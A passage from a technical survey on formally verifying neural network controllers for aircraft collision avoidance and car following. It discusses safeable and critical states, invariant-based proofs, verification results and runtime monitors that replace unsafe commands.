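The rule may be stricter than necessary and forbid commands that would not lead to a collision. Suppose the rule for the wall example permitted a command only if the vehicle could safely repeat it forever. It would never permit "advance", because repeating that command eventually drives the vehicle into the wall, so network A would fail the check even though it always stops in time.

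*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid this problem with a weaker requirement. It calls an advisory safeable if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, a strong reversal or a stronger advisory in the same direction can still prevent a collision. A network fails if it issues an advisory that is not safeable in a state where another advisory would be. Checking nine VerticalCAS networks took 42,032 queries and 11 hours, and 3,957 of the queries (about 9.4%) produced a violation. Two thirds of the violations were "clear of conflict" advisories.

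Even this requirement was too strict. The regions where a climb and a descent are not safeable can meet at a single point, and a network passes only if it switches between the two advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues do not think a trained network can do this in every situation. They suggest starting from states where at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network some room to switch.

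Their check also assumes the worst case for horizontal motion, because the networks receive the time until horizontal separation is lost but not the closing speed. The requirement therefore covers an intruder that stays within 500 ft horizontally forever. An intruder that closes at 1,000 ft per second leaves that range within one second, so an advisory that fails the check may be harmless in that encounter.

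A violation may also lie in a state that no encounter reaches. Julian and Kochenderfer's graph starts at the edge of the range in which the system operates, so it includes only states that the networks might lead to, apart from rounding to cells. Teuber and colleagues check every state in the invariant, including those that the other networks would have kept the aircraft from reaching. This is one reason why the VerticalCAS networks in the graph study could be proved safe while others failed Teuber and colleagues' check. Another is that the networks differ. Those in the graph study have 125 ReLU nodes each, and those in the other two studies have 270.

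A tree lets a network make a poor choice and correct it a few seconds later, because only the resulting positions count, but the proof holds only up to the time limit. A proof by invariant has no time limit, but every choice has to be acceptable in every state of the invariant. A looser rule for acceptable choices permits more commands, but it is harder to find and to prove safe.

### Checking only the critical states

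Most of the time, the next command makes no difference to safety because there is still time to correct it. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, divide the states accordingly:

- In a safeable state, the controller can issue any command now and still guarantee safety at the next step.
- In a critical state, it has to issue a suitable command immediately.
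- In an unsafe state, no command guarantees safety, although a collision may still not happen.
- In a fail state, a collision has happened or is unavoidable.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, divides states into safeable, critical and unsafe ones to reduce the number in which a network has to be checked. Here "safeable" describes a state, not a single advisory. From a safeable state, every command leads to another safeable state or to a critical one, so the network has to be checked only in the critical states. If it chooses a suitable command in every critical state, the safeable and critical states together form an invariant, and the aircraft never enter an unsafe state.

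Genin and colleagues' test case is a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, but its vertical acceleration is limited to three quarters of the ownship's. The network has two hidden layers of 16 nodes. The researchers divided the relative altitude, the relative vertical speed and the remaining time into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8%, contained critical states. For each of these cubes, they computed which accelerations take the ownship safely above or below the intruder. The solver Z3 then searched for a state in the cube where the network outputs any other acceleration.

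Only 21,400 of the critical cubes passed. Because the computed limits are approximate, a cube can fail without a real danger, but more than 90% of the failed cubes contained an actual counterexample, assuming the intruder is actively trying to cause a collision. In random scenarios, only 9.9% of encounters visited a critical cube, which makes collisions less likely, but the network remains unsafe against an intruder that is trying to collide.

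Reducing the number of states does not by itself make the check fast enough for larger networks. Teuber and colleagues applied a version of the method to their car-following network, and Z3 had not finished after 50 hours.

The game has a single network and no selection rule, so it does not use the previous command. For ACAS Xu, a verifier would have to find the critical states for each previous command and, in those states, check the network that runs after that command. The definitions by Kouskoulas and colleagues already allow for commands the aircraft has received but not yet carried out, so they can also describe a one-period delay.

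The group had previously worked on fallback controllers that take over in critical states. According to *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), the network and the fallback controller can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from reaching its goal. This led the group to look for guarantees about the network itself.

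### Extensions since 2025

The car-following study assumed that the car in front drives at a constant speed. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) let the other car accelerate and brake, and let the controlled car's reaction time and braking power vary within bounds. They proved a rule safe for trips of any length in a single lane. Two trained networks violated the rule in many states. Prebet and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the written specification and the simulator used for training.

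They also describe how to use such a rule while the system is running. A monitor can replace a forbidden command with one from a fallback controller or select the network's best-scoring permitted command. If the network is a classifier that scores every command, the second option needs no separate fallback controller, but each state of the invariant must have at least one permitted command on the list.

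*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) deals with rounding errors, which the original method ignores. It describes the system as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other disturbs the measurements, the computation and the commands within fixed limits. The proof must hold for every such disturbance. With an unsafe limit of exactly 1, the wall example would fail this test, as it fails Blanc's robustness test. To pass, the rule and the network's threshold would both need a small margin.

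Other work aims to produce the rule automatically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2026) starts from a control invariant set, in which every state has some command that keeps the system in the set. From this set it computes which commands to permit and a formal proof that they are safe.
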